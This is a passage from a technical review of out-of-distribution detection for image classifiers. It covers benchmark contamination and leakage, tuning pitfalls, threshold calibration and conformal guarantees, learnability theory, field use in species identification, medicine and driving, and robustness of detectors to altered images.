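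They also ran the detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so AUROC should be 0.5 whatever the novel images are. But the detectors tended to rate blurred photographs as novel and noisy ones as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD, AUROC stayed close to 0.5, which suggests that no simple visual property separates its images from ImageNet's.

Drawings and sculptures are an extreme change in appearance, and classifiers often get them wrong, so flagging such an image may be useful even though its class is known. Long and colleagues trained networks to recognise 300 kinds of object in five visual styles, then showed them the same objects in a sixth. For quick line drawings, where the network named 14.5% of the objects correctly, softmax had an AUROC of 0.804. For clip art, where the network named 61.7% correctly, the AUROC was 0.530. Some of the response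 to style therefore reflects difficulty in classifying the image. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses "full-spectrum" tests, which count images of known classes under covariate shift as known, so a detector is penalised for flagging them.

Detectors also respond to meaning. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) divided CIFAR-100's classes into ten groups by how close their names are in meaning to CIFAR-10's class names. One of the closest groups includes buses and pickup trucks, while one of the most distant includes keyboards and bottles. The closer groups were harder to detect. All the groups come from CIFAR-100, so a difference in source cannot explain the pattern.

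Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the usual pairs of datasets are arbitrary and too easy. By then a large pretrained network had reached an AUROC above 0.995 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the novel images. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues trained a GAN to generate images that look like the training data but make an ensemble of classifiers disagree. Detectors did worse on these images, but the models that did better on them also tended to do better on the usual pairs. This is some evidence that cross-dataset tests can rank models sensibly even when the scores are too high. However, the method uses classifier disagreement as a stand-in for a new class, so a generated image need not show any real object.

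### Known objects in the novel images

Because ImageNet has 1,000 known classes, photographs that contain none of them are hard to find. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers commonly use as novel data for ImageNet. They counted an image as known if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

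| Novel test set | Images containing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard (other ImageNet classes) | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the labels, since Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". In other cases, the image happens to contain a known object, as when a picture labelled "table knife" also shows a plate, or a picture of a striped texture shows a zebra.

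These images limit how low FPR95 can go. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of known objects would accept about 95% of the 57% of Species images that contain known objects, so its FPR95 would be about 54%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were images containing known objects.

Test images contaminated with known classes can lower the scores of better classifiers the most. In one example, the image shows a flying fox, a novel class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A large vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the test counted the image as wrongly accepted. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled it "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a correct rejection. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points for softmax probability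 and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score, so contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean alternative, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), by inspecting every image themselves and keeping 5,879 in 64 classes. They chose the classes for difficulty and variety, so a score on NINCO does not estimate how often a deployed detector would fail.

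Their definition of a known image is strict. Someone who cares only about the main subject of a photograph would call the flying fox novel and would find less contamination. With samples of 400, the larger percentages could also be off by about five points either way. Still, there is enough contamination to change the interpretation of some near-novelty results on ImageNet. Mahalanobis++ accepted 64% of the images labeled novel in tests that included SSB-hard, but some of the accepted images probably contained known objects.

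### Held-out classes in the middle of the known ones

Hold-out-class tests avoid most differences in source, but the held-out class may lie among the known ones instead of outside them. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, studied a version without class labels, in which a detector learns from nine classes mixed together and should then flag the tenth. To measure how much the classes overlap, they defined neighbourhood leakage. For image i with label y_i, it is the share of its k nearest neighbours that have a different label:

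ℓ_k(i) = (1/k) Σ_j 1[y_j ≠ y_i]

The sum runs over the k neighbours, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of a cat picture are three cats, four dogs, two frogs and a deer. Seven of them are not cats, so the picture's leakage is 0.7. The dataset's leakage is the average over all images. It would be 0 if every image's neighbours all belonged to its own class, and about 0.9 if ten equally common classes were mixed at random.

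Leakage depends on how one measures the distance between images. Ascárate and colleagues measured it between either raw pixels or the codes of a variational autoencoder trained on the known images. For each measure, they held out every class in turn and ran three standard detectors, which gives 30 AUROCs per row of the table. Imagenette contains photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Distance between | Leakage | AUROCs below 0.5 |
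|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Autoencoder codes | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder codes | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette | Autoencoder codes | 0.84 | 50% |

On CIFAR-10, the detectors ranked the held-out class as more familiar than the known ones almost as often as more novel. Few of the AUROCs were close to chance (0.5). With pixels, only 13% were within 0.05 of it. If cats are held out and their nearest neighbours are dogs and frogs, a distance-based detector will give the cats low novelty scores and may give higher scores to an unusual picture from a known class, such as a brightly coloured truck.

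Reversing the score does not help. If a detector scores 0.35 with one class held out and 0.65 with another, reversing it only swaps the two results. An operator does not know which kind of novelty will appear. Ascárate and colleagues argue that a test like this cannot show that a detector can detect anomalies in general, even if a more elaborate detector scores above 0.5 on each class.

The argument is convincing for the distances they tested, but those used only pixels and autoencoder codes. Features from a trained classifier can group images by class much better, and Ahmed and Courville's classifiers did better than chance even on automobiles, a difficult case. The index is also an imperfect guide to detection performance. On Fashion-MNIST, switching from pixels to autoencoder codes barely changed leakage but raised the share of AUROCs below chance from 3% to 23%.

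### Labels decide what a test can show

A classifier's known labels also limit which novel classes it can detect. Long and colleagues analysed a linear classifier whose known classes are Gaussian clouds with centres μ₁ to μ_k. They define the semantic difference space as all the directions one can build from the differences between these centres:

S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k)

Long and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, training drives the classifier's weights to zero in every direction outside S. If a novel class differs from a known one only in those directions, the classifier's outputs for the two have the same distribution, so no score computed from the outputs can separate them. They extend the result to nonlinear networks only under strong assumptions, including independent inputs, so it suggests how real networks behave but doesn't guarantee it.

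Their experiment with dogs gives more direct evidence. They trained one network on 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another on the same breeds merged into a single "dog" class, alongside 99 classes of other things. They then showed both networks 26 new breeds. The choice of labels mattered far more than the choice of detector. All 15 detectors they tried had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.53 with merged labels, while most scored between 0.69 and 0.77 with separate labels.

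A new dog breed is a poor test for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has only one label for dogs and is right to call any breed "dog". Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a harder case, in which a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may learn the categories "animal" and "vehicle", making it debatable whether a cat should count as novel. For an operator who needs to know when the label "dog" is wrong, a cat is novel, so the test correctly records a failure when the detector misses it.

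Long and colleagues also suggest checking a benchmark with a linear classifier trained on both known and novel images, much like the one Li and colleagues used. For SSB-hard, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.968, while the best detector reached 0.772. They take the gap as room for improvement. However, the same check gave 0.987 for ImageNet-C, which contains only damaged pictures of known classes. A high result can therefore come from differences in appearance, so it is weak evidence of how much information the features contain about novelty.

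### A trained class used as novel

A researcher who wants a difficult test may pick a novel class that resembles the others and forget that the network was trained on it. Balachandran made this mistake with a document classifier, using memos as the novel class although they were among the training classes. A detector based on how the network responds when parts of it are switched off had an AUROC of 0.326. The detector had used the memos in the training set as examples of known documents, so scoring memos as familiar was correct.

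Balachandran deleted memos from the training data, trained five new networks, and measured an AUROC of 0.911 for the same detector. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose from 0.555 to 0.937, and that of nearest-neighbour distance rose from 0.634 to 0.924.

When a supposedly novel class was included in training by mistake, a linear classifier with access to the labels separates it almost perfectly, because the network learned to separate it, while ordinary detectors do badly. Balachandran's rule raises an alarm when the labelled classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the better of two ordinary detectors scores below 0.65. On networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and raised one false alarm in 32 correct set-ups. Both misses involved CIFAR-10's cat class, one with each of two network designs.

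For 20 of the correct set-ups, Balachandran removed the class from the detector's data but did not retrain the network. The better detector's AUROC then rose from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00. This shows that the detector's data caused the low scores, but the high scores do not measure novelty detection either. The network had trained on labelled examples of the class, so the class was much easier to separate than a new one would be. A valid hold-out-class test has to remove the class from both the network's training data and the detector's data.

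Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 standard combinations of a trained network and a novel dataset, including CIFAR-10 with house numbers, textures and Fashion-MNIST. The rule flagged only a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10. This was a false alarm, since the two datasets share no classes and the pair is just hard to tell apart. The audit therefore found no case of this mistake, which is reassuring but not surprising, because a cross-dataset test takes its novel images from a dataset that the network did not train on. The audit did not cover published one-class or hold-out-class tests, and it could not detect the other kinds of overlap described above.

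Neighbourhood leakage does not detect the mistake. In Balachandran's experiments it averaged 0.087 when the mistake was present and 0.094 when it was absent. Both values are low because the network had trained on most of the classes in the experiment, and a trained class forms a tight group in the network's features, where neighbours mostly share a label. A new class might not be as well separated.

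### Fitting a detector to one kind of novelty

Some detectors use novel images to set their parameters. Researchers usually test such a detector on other images from the same novel dataset, which rules out memorising individual images but does not show whether the detector has learned to recognise that dataset. To measure this effect, Lee and Kang fitted each detector twice, once with half of the novel dataset used in the test and once with images from all the other novel datasets instead. Both versions used the same known images and the same test images.

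The table gives average AUROCs. The starting point is a score of Lee and Kang's own with nothing to tune.

| What the researchers fitted to novel images | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, dataset withheld | ImageNet, dataset seen | ImageNet, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| One constant | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Weights on 13 summary measures | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
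| Weights on all the features | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

When Lee and Kang withheld the whole novel dataset from fitting, AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 94.51% to 74.70% for the detector with weights on all the features. That detector had looked best, but it now did worse than the detector with nothing to tune. On ImageNet, fitting still helped, but only about a quarter of the apparent gain remained.

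The effect depended on whether the detector could tell which known class an image was close to, not on the number of parameters. Pictures of textures, for example, might lie closer to some known classes than to others, and a detector can learn that pattern without learning anything about house numbers. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary measures as the input and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, which changed the AUROC on withheld datasets by only a third of a point. When the input was a list of distances to every known class, seeing the test dataset added 16.8 points on CIFAR-100. Sorting the distances by size, which hides the class each belongs to, reduced the gain to 6.8 points.

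Lee and Kang derive a formula for detectors that use a weighted sum of features. Let Δ_t be the shift from the average known image to the average image in novel dataset t, and let θ_t be its angle to the average shift of the other novel datasets. The loss of separation when dataset t is withheld is

‖Δ_t‖ × (1 − cos θ_t)

with lengths measured in standard deviations. Suppose the shift has length 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 for a detector that has seen the dataset. If the other datasets shift in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the detector loses 0.2 of that separation and still scores 0.90. If the cosine is 0.4, it loses 1.2 and scores 0.71. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973.

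Benchmarks often set aside one novel dataset for tuning. Lee and Kang found this harmless when tuning a single constant. Their two ways of fitting it gave AUROCs within 0.02 points of each other on both benchmarks. ODIN's original procedure, which used images from each test dataset, was riskier.

The size of the inflation may depend on the benchmark. Lee and Kang had only five novel datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100, and the inflation was still shrinking as they added more of them to the fitting data. They also tried only two fitting methods. Still, the finding suggests that a detector facing unseen kinds of novelty would probably do worse than Li and colleagues' linear classifiers, which were trained on the novel dataset itself.

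### Comparisons that hold up on the small datasets

The one-class tests on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and cats versus dogs hold up fairly well under these audits. The known and novel images come from the same dataset, and detectors that learn only from the known class cannot train on the novel one. Detectors that recognise transformations beat the earlier boundary, reconstruction and density methods by more than 20 points on both CIFAR-10 and cats versus dogs. None of the problems above is likely to explain gaps that large, although backgrounds may still help with some CIFAR-10 classes.

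Small gaps between methods are much less reliable. On CIFAR-10, less than one point separates CSI from Sohn and colleagues' version with rotated and mirrored copies. They chose the settings for that version using novel images. In Lee and Kang's experiments, tuning one constant on the test dataset added 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. The order of the leading methods on CIFAR-10 could therefore change under a stricter procedure.

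On Fashion-MNIST, about three-quarters of an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space belong to its own class. The test therefore gives consistent rankings, but mostly for a problem that comparing pixels already solves.

In hold-out-class tests on CIFAR-10, the features a detector uses matter. Detectors trained without labels on pixels or autoencoder codes give results that change direction depending on which class is held out, so their averages mean very little. Ahmed and Courville's classifiers never trained on the held-out class, so their average improvement from adding rotation prediction is credible.

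When CIFAR-10 is the known data and house numbers, TinyImageNet or Fashion-MNIST are the novel data, a near-perfect score is weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes, because it may be recognising the look of a different dataset. CIFAR-100 is better novel data because its images have the same format as CIFAR-10's and, according to a check by Yang, Wang and colleagues, the two datasets share no classes. A Gaussian on DINOv3 features beats CSI in that test, and the difference in dataset look probably doesn't explain its lead, though overlap with DINOv3's training images may have contributed.

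## Thresholds, false alarms and use in the field

To set a detector's threshold without any novel images, operators set aside some known images for calibration, score each one for novelty, and sort the scores. With 1,000 calibration images, a threshold equal to the 950th lowest score accepts 950 of them and flags the other 50, so it should accept about 95% of future known images.

This works only if the calibration images resemble the known images that the detector will meet. They should not be training images, because a network usually fits those better than new ones, and a threshold based on their scores would be too low. The mix of classes should also match. Suppose a threshold flags 2% of cats and 8% of dogs. With equal numbers of each in the calibration set, the measured false-alarm rate is 5%. If 90% of the known images in use show dogs and the rest show cats, the actual rate is 7.4%.

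### When novel images are rare

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are novel. Its detector accepts 95% of known images and catches 40% of novel ones, as Lee and Kang's detector did on near novelty with ImageNet. The table compares the result with a one-class test on CIFAR-10, using the same detector and threshold.

| | 1% of images novel | One-class test |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | 9,900 | 1,000 |
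| Novel images | 100 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 495 | 50 |
| Novel images caught | 40 | 3,600 |
| Novel images missed | 60 | 5,400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7% | 99% |

In general, if a share π of the images is novel, and the detector flags a share r of the novel images and a share f of the known ones, then

share of flags that are right = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

When π is small, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching more novel images does. If the detector in the example caught all 100 novel images, 17% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught only 40 but flagged 0.5% of known images instead of 5%, 45% would be correct. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then also catches fewer novel images.

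The accepted images matter as well, since nobody checks them. In the example, the detector accepts 9,465 images, of which 60 (0.63%) are novel, compared with 1% without a detector. The safeguard therefore removes less than half of the risk, and staff have to look at about 13 flagged images for each novel one they find.

A recent test by Tan and colleagues, who applied CUBE to insect photographs from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, shows the same effect. CUBE had an AUROC of 0.961 and accepted only 16% of novel images at the usual threshold, but its average precision was 0.388, probably because novel insects were rare in the test. One of the weaker detectors had an AUROC of 0.780 but an average precision of only 0.022, so the share of novel images was probably about 2% or less. If 1% of images were novel, about one in seven of CUBE's flags at the usual threshold would be correct.

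Operators rarely know the share of novel images in advance. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 90% of Earth's species are completely unknown. Most photographs show common species, so the share of novel images will usually be much lower, but it could differ greatly between a Danish garden and a tropical forest. Before choosing a threshold, an operator can estimate the share by having an expert label a random sample of incoming images.

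### What a guarantee covers

Statisticians can attach a guarantee to the false-alarm rate of any detector, however it computes its scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from a set of n calibration images and give each new image x a p-value:

p(x) = [1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high as x] / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. An operator who wants at most 5% false alarms flags every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less. This works because a known image from the same source as the calibration images is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of being in the top 50.

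That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, and the true false-alarm rate for any one set may be higher. With 999 images, the true rate will usually lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%, and with 99 images the range is roughly three times as wide. Bates and colleagues point out that a company that uses a single calibration set for every later image may want a stronger guarantee.

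They therefore construct p-values that are valid for at least a chosen fraction of calibration sets, such as 90%. A simple older method shows what this costs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate at every threshold is no more than

observed rate + √[log(2/δ) / (2n)]

For 1,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1, the added margin is 3.9 percentage points. A threshold that flags 5% of the calibration images then guarantees only that the true false-alarm rate is below 8.9%. To guarantee 5%, the operator would have to flag 1.1% of the calibration images, and would miss more novel images. Bates and colleagues developed margins that are much smaller at low false-alarm rates, where detectors normally operate.

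They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, keeps the average share of wrong flags below a target α when it uses conformal p-values. In the example above, 93% of flags were wrong. For a batch of m images, the procedure finds the largest number r such that at least r images have p-values of rα/m or less, and flags those images.

With a target of 10%, the procedure can flag 100 of the 10,000 images only if at least 100 have p-values of 0.001 or less. Flagging fewer would require even smaller p-values, but 999 calibration images allow none below 0.001. At least 100 images would therefore have to score higher than every calibration image. About ten known images would do so by chance, so the other 90 would have to come from the 100 novel ones. A detector that catches only 40% of novel images at a much looser threshold cannot reach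 that number, so the procedure would flag nothing. It would meet its 10% target but miss every novel image. A far larger calibration set would at least let it flag the few most extreme novel images.

None of these guarantees limits how many novel images a detector misses. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy the 5% guarantee and miss 95% of the novel images. The guarantees also depend on future known images coming from the same source as the calibration images, and a new camera can break that condition.

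### Whether any method could guarantee few misses

A guarantee on misses would need some assumption about the novel images. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when such a guarantee is possible in principle. They combine the two kinds of error in one risk. For a single known class, the risk of a detector h is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

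where R_in is the rate of false alarms, R_out is the rate of misses, and α is the share of novel images. They call OOD detection learnable if some training method, using known images only, gets ever closer to the lowest achievable risk as the number of training images grows. It must do this for every pair of known and novel distributions under consideration. Since nobody knows α in advance, it must also do this for every α.

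Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if a linear condition holds:

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

Both minimums on the right are zero, because a detector can avoid every false alarm by accepting all images, or every miss by flagging them all. The condition therefore requires a detector that makes no errors. If some images could come from either the known or the novel distribution, no such detector exists, so no method works for all possible pairs of distributions.

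Ruling out overlap between known and novel images does not guarantee that a detector can learn to separate them, because training images are finite in number and the space between them might contain more known images or a novel class. Fang and colleagues show that detectors built from fully connected networks can learn to handle every non-overlapping pair of known and novel image sets only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this offers little practical reassurance. The results are more encouraging when the set of possibilities is narrower, for example when novel images differ clearly from known ones in both meaning and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

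Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this picture too pessimistic. They relax the definition so that the number of training images needed may depend on the distributions, with no limit fixed in advance. Detection of arbitrary non-overlapping classes remains impossible even then. It becomes possible if every novel image lies more than some distance τ from every known one. The detector that achieves this is easy to describe. It flags an image x when

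min_i ‖x − x_i‖ > τ

where the x_i are the training images. It can never accept a novel image, because novel images are always farther than τ from known ones. Its false alarms become rarer as the training images fill in the space that known images occupy. This is a nearest-neighbour detector whose threshold comes from the gap between known and novel images instead of from a false-alarm rate.

An operator cannot tell from known images how large the gap is between their features and those of novel images, or whether there is a gap at all. In one classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks, the features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, so there was no gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because the usual benchmarks happen to have convenient properties such as this gap. An operator who relies on a low miss rate is therefore assuming something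 about the novel classes, and can test that assumption only on examples of those classes.

### Novelty or different lighting

Guarantees about false alarms also fail when conditions change, and changes in lighting or colour are routine. Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, measured how well common scores separate such changes from new classes. The experiment treated five CIFAR-10 classes as known. Some batches contained ordinary images of these classes, others contained images of them with altered lighting and colour, and the remaining batches drew half their images from novel classes.

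Softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance all separated the novel batches from the ordinary ones, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.57 when the novel batches were compared with batches that had altered lighting and colour. An operator who saw the scores rise would have had almost no way to tell whether a new class had appeared or the lighting or colour had changed.

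Oda then compared batches differently, using two small networks trained to distinguish a new batch from a reference batch. One network receives only the features of each image, and the other also receives the correct label. If the batches differ only in lighting, the features are enough to distinguish them and the labels don't help. If the labels do help, the relation between images and labels has changed, as it does when a new class appears. This comparison separated novel batches from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.99.

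The comparison, however, requires someone to label every batch and mark the novel images as "other", by which point a person has already found them. Oda shows that the classifier's own predictions can't replace these labels, because a prediction computed from an image contains no information beyond what is in the image. The comparison is therefore useful for diagnosing a problem once delayed labels arrive, but it cannot flag a single image as it comes in.

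Features that hardly change with the light would avoid much of the problem, so the argument does not prove that every detector must confuse novelty with lighting. Oda repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 with a large network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and single-image scores had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.70 against ordinary images and 0.65 to 0.68 against altered ones. Oda interprets the second range as the same failure, but the two ranges are almost identical. With this network, the change in lighting seems to have done little extra harm, and the main weakness seems to have been in recognising the new classes at all.

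An operator can partly correct for this by collecting calibration images under each set of conditions and setting a separate threshold for each. A wildlife camera, for example, could have one threshold for daylight images and another for infrared images at night. This brings the false-alarm rate back to its target, but it does not restore the detector's ability to separate known animals from novel ones. If both get similar scores at night, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known animals will also accept about 95% of the novel ones.

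### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse the image. *COOD*, by Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, describes how a phone app for identifying species could use flags to turn away selfies and landscapes, or to help the user take a better picture. A false alarm then delays the user by a few seconds. In a clinic, refusing irrelevant images can keep them from reaching a diagnostic model. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of systems that read photographs of the retina, where pictures of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can enter the workflow by accident. Without a filter, the system may still return a probability of disease for these images.

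Expert review costs much more, so the number of flags has to fit the time experts have. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for medical images that sends physicians at most 5% of cases. The detector uses the scores of earlier images to estimate a boundary between known and novel ones. For review, it picks images just on the accepted side of that boundary, where an unnoticed novel disease would do the most harm. The physician gives a diagnosis, and the system checks whether it belongs to a known class.

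Each answer also changes the scores of later images. With scores written so that higher means more novel, the adjustment is

new score = s(x) + β × [sim_novel(x) − sim_known(x) + H(x)]

Here sim_novel and sim_known are the image's highest similarities to confirmed novel and confirmed known cases, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. H is 1 if the closest confirmed case is novel, −1 if it is known, and 0 if no confirmed case has a similarity of at least 0.8. The network does not change.

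On four medical benchmarks, this reduced the average FPR95 of an existing detector from 72.6% to 60.3%. FPR95 fell from 51.3% to 22.4% on slides of colorectal tissue and from 85.4% to 67.7% on one set of skin growths, but by 2 points or less on the other two benchmarks. Most of the average gain came from remembering the answers rather than from choosing cases carefully. When Ye and colleagues sent random cases for review and kept the same adjustment, the average FPR95 was 62.5%, and random choice did better on the colorectal slides. They used the dataset's labels in place of physicians' answers, so every answer was correct and immediate, which would not be true in a hospital.

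A third option is to give a broader label. In the species system that Hogeweg and colleagues studied, a top-level model sorts images into eight groups, such as plants, fungi and vertebrates, and separate models name the species. If the detector flags an image at the species level, the system could still report "vertebrate", which may be all a user needs. On known images, the top-level model is right 93.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the Norwegian vertebrate model. An operator would have to measure separately how often the broad label is right for new species.

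When flagged images keep showing the same unfamiliar thing, developers can add it as a new class. Heidari and colleagues built a system that learns classes in stages without storing earlier images, and it reached 88.6% accuracy after learning CIFAR-100 five classes at a time. They tested its novelty scores separately and did not set a threshold for use. Oda's comparison of labelled batches can help developers decide whether to add a class. In a stream of 40 batches, it opened a new classifier as soon as novel classes appeared and kept the old one when only the lighting changed. Adding a class changes which images count as known, so the operator needs new calibration images and a new threshold.

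### Tests close to real use

Species recognition has some of the most realistic tests, because the photographs come from the people who would use the system. Hogeweg and colleagues worked with field observations of 972 kinds of vertebrate found in Norway. Their detector uses a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to combine 19 scores, including softmax probability and several distances to neighbouring training images. They set the threshold to flag 1% of the known images that the species model had labelled correctly. The table gives the share of novel images caught.

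| Novel images | Combined detector | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures without organisms | 94.6% | 55.3% |
| Norwegian organisms other than vertebrates | 91.3% | 57.7% |
| Vertebrates not found in Norway | 65.7% | 28.7% |

These are good results for such a low false-alarm rate, although the last row is based on only 230 images. They probably overstate performance on unexpected kinds of novelty, because the random forest was trained on other images from the same three novel sets. Lee and Kang found that detectors trained this way do worse on novel datasets that were not used in training.

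The study also shows why calling every flagged image of a known species a false alarm can be misleading. The same threshold flagged 15% of the images that the species model had confidently given a very wrong label, and 36% of its other mistakes. Suppose 10,000 such observations include 100 vertebrates from outside Norway. The detector would then flag about 66 novel animals, 340 known animals with the wrong label and 85 known animals with the right one. About 13% of the flags would be for novel species, while 83% would be for images the classifier had got wrong, including those of novel species. The detector is therefore a much better safeguard than the 13% suggests for an operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers.

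Not every novelty score brings this benefit. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report that feature-based scores designed for OOD detection consistently do worse than softmax probability at finding mislabelled images of known classes. They combined softmax probability with an image's distance from correctly labelled training images of the predicted class, measured after removing the main directions of variation in the features. This combined score matched or beat softmax probability alone in 382 of 385 tests under changed conditions. An operator who wants to catch both novel images and mislabelled images of known classes should therefore measure how well a score detects each.

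Tan and colleagues' tests on insects are more recent and use stronger competitors. CUBE trains on images of other species as well as the known ones, to learn the limits of each known species. On Central American insects, its AUROC was 0.958 for unknown local species and 0.991 for insects other than moths. Adding the location of each photograph raised these scores slightly, to 0.960 and 0.995. However, information that helps where a detector was developed may not help elsewhere. On Barro Colorado Island, the version with locations accepted 19.5% of novel images at the usual threshold, compared with 16.1% for the version without them.

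In medicine, results depend mostly on how unusual the novel images are. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a system with a clinical interface that checks each image before classifying it. In testing, the check raised one false alarm among 50 brain scans and missed none of the 50 other images. With so few images, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10% and the true miss rate as high as about 6%. The novel images were also easy to detect, since they were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. The developers plan to add CT scans and damaged MRI slices.

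In the benchmarks that Ye and colleagues used, the novel diseases or tissue types resemble the known ones, and even the improved detector accepted 60% of novel images. A hospital could reasonably use such detectors to keep out images of the wrong kind, but the evidence does not support relying on them to detect a new disease.

Mistakes are more dangerous in driving, and there is less time to respond to them. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) describes a car with two monitors. One checks whether the car follows safety rules, and the other whether its camera images resemble the training data. If either raises an alarm, the car switches to a safe fallback, such as reduced operation, and records the data so that engineers can improve the system.

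For their baseline autoencoder, Rausch and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on training images. They tested the novelty detectors on handwritten characters, with seven digits as the known classes and the other three digits plus nine letters as the novel ones. Their best version found all the novel characters. Engineers had already tried the behaviour monitor on German highways, but this study did not include a road test of the novelty detector, and results on handwritten characters are very weak evidence of whether it would recognise an unfamiliar vehicle in the rain.

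These studies tested detectors on stored images with known labels, not in daily use, so they don't show how many flags staff would receive, how often staff would overrule them, or whether staff would begin to ignore them. Misses are especially hard to count in use because nobody looks at accepted images. In the example with 10,000 images, an expert who checked a random 500 of the accepted ones would expect to find about three novel images. A reliable estimate of the miss rate would take several thousand checks.

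### Deliberately altered images

The novel images discussed so far were accidental. Someone can also deliberately get an image past a detector by altering it slightly, in ways a person would hardly notice, to lower its novelty score. Bergman and Hoshen tested this on their own detector, which relies on identifying transformations. They assumed the attacker knows the network's design and the training data.

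Bergman and Hoshen tested an attack that uses one network to alter novel images. The alterations raised that network's accuracy at identifying the images' transformations by an average of 12.8%, but raised the accuracy of another network, trained with a different random selection of transformations, by only 3%. Choosing transformations at random and keeping the choice secret therefore weakens this attack. The test did not measure detection, so it does not show how many altered images would have gone undetected.

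More recently, *RODEO* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.874 on the one-class test with CIFAR-10 for detectors trained specifically to resist altered images. Under the strongest attacks, which use full knowledge of the network, the average fell to about 0.70. With cats as the known class, AUROC fell from 0.740 to 0.536, close to chance. Attacks made without access to the network lowered the average only to 0.856.

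An attacker may also alter known images so that the detector flags them, which would flood reviewers with false alarms. *HALO* (2025) measured both kinds of attack with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data. The scores, which appear to be AUROCs, were 0.869 on unaltered images, about 0.69 when the attacker altered only the known or only the novel images, and 0.494 when the attacker altered both.

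Detectors with this resistance are less accurate on ordinary images. CSI scored about 7 points higher than *RODEO* on the same one-class test, and a Gaussian on DINOv3 features scored about 10 points higher than *HALO* on the same pair of datasets. An operator whose users have no reason to cheat, such as a wildlife survey, will usually do better with the more accurate detector. If someone would gain from fooling the system, keeping the network private helps considerably, but even the resistant detectors are too weak to be the only defence.
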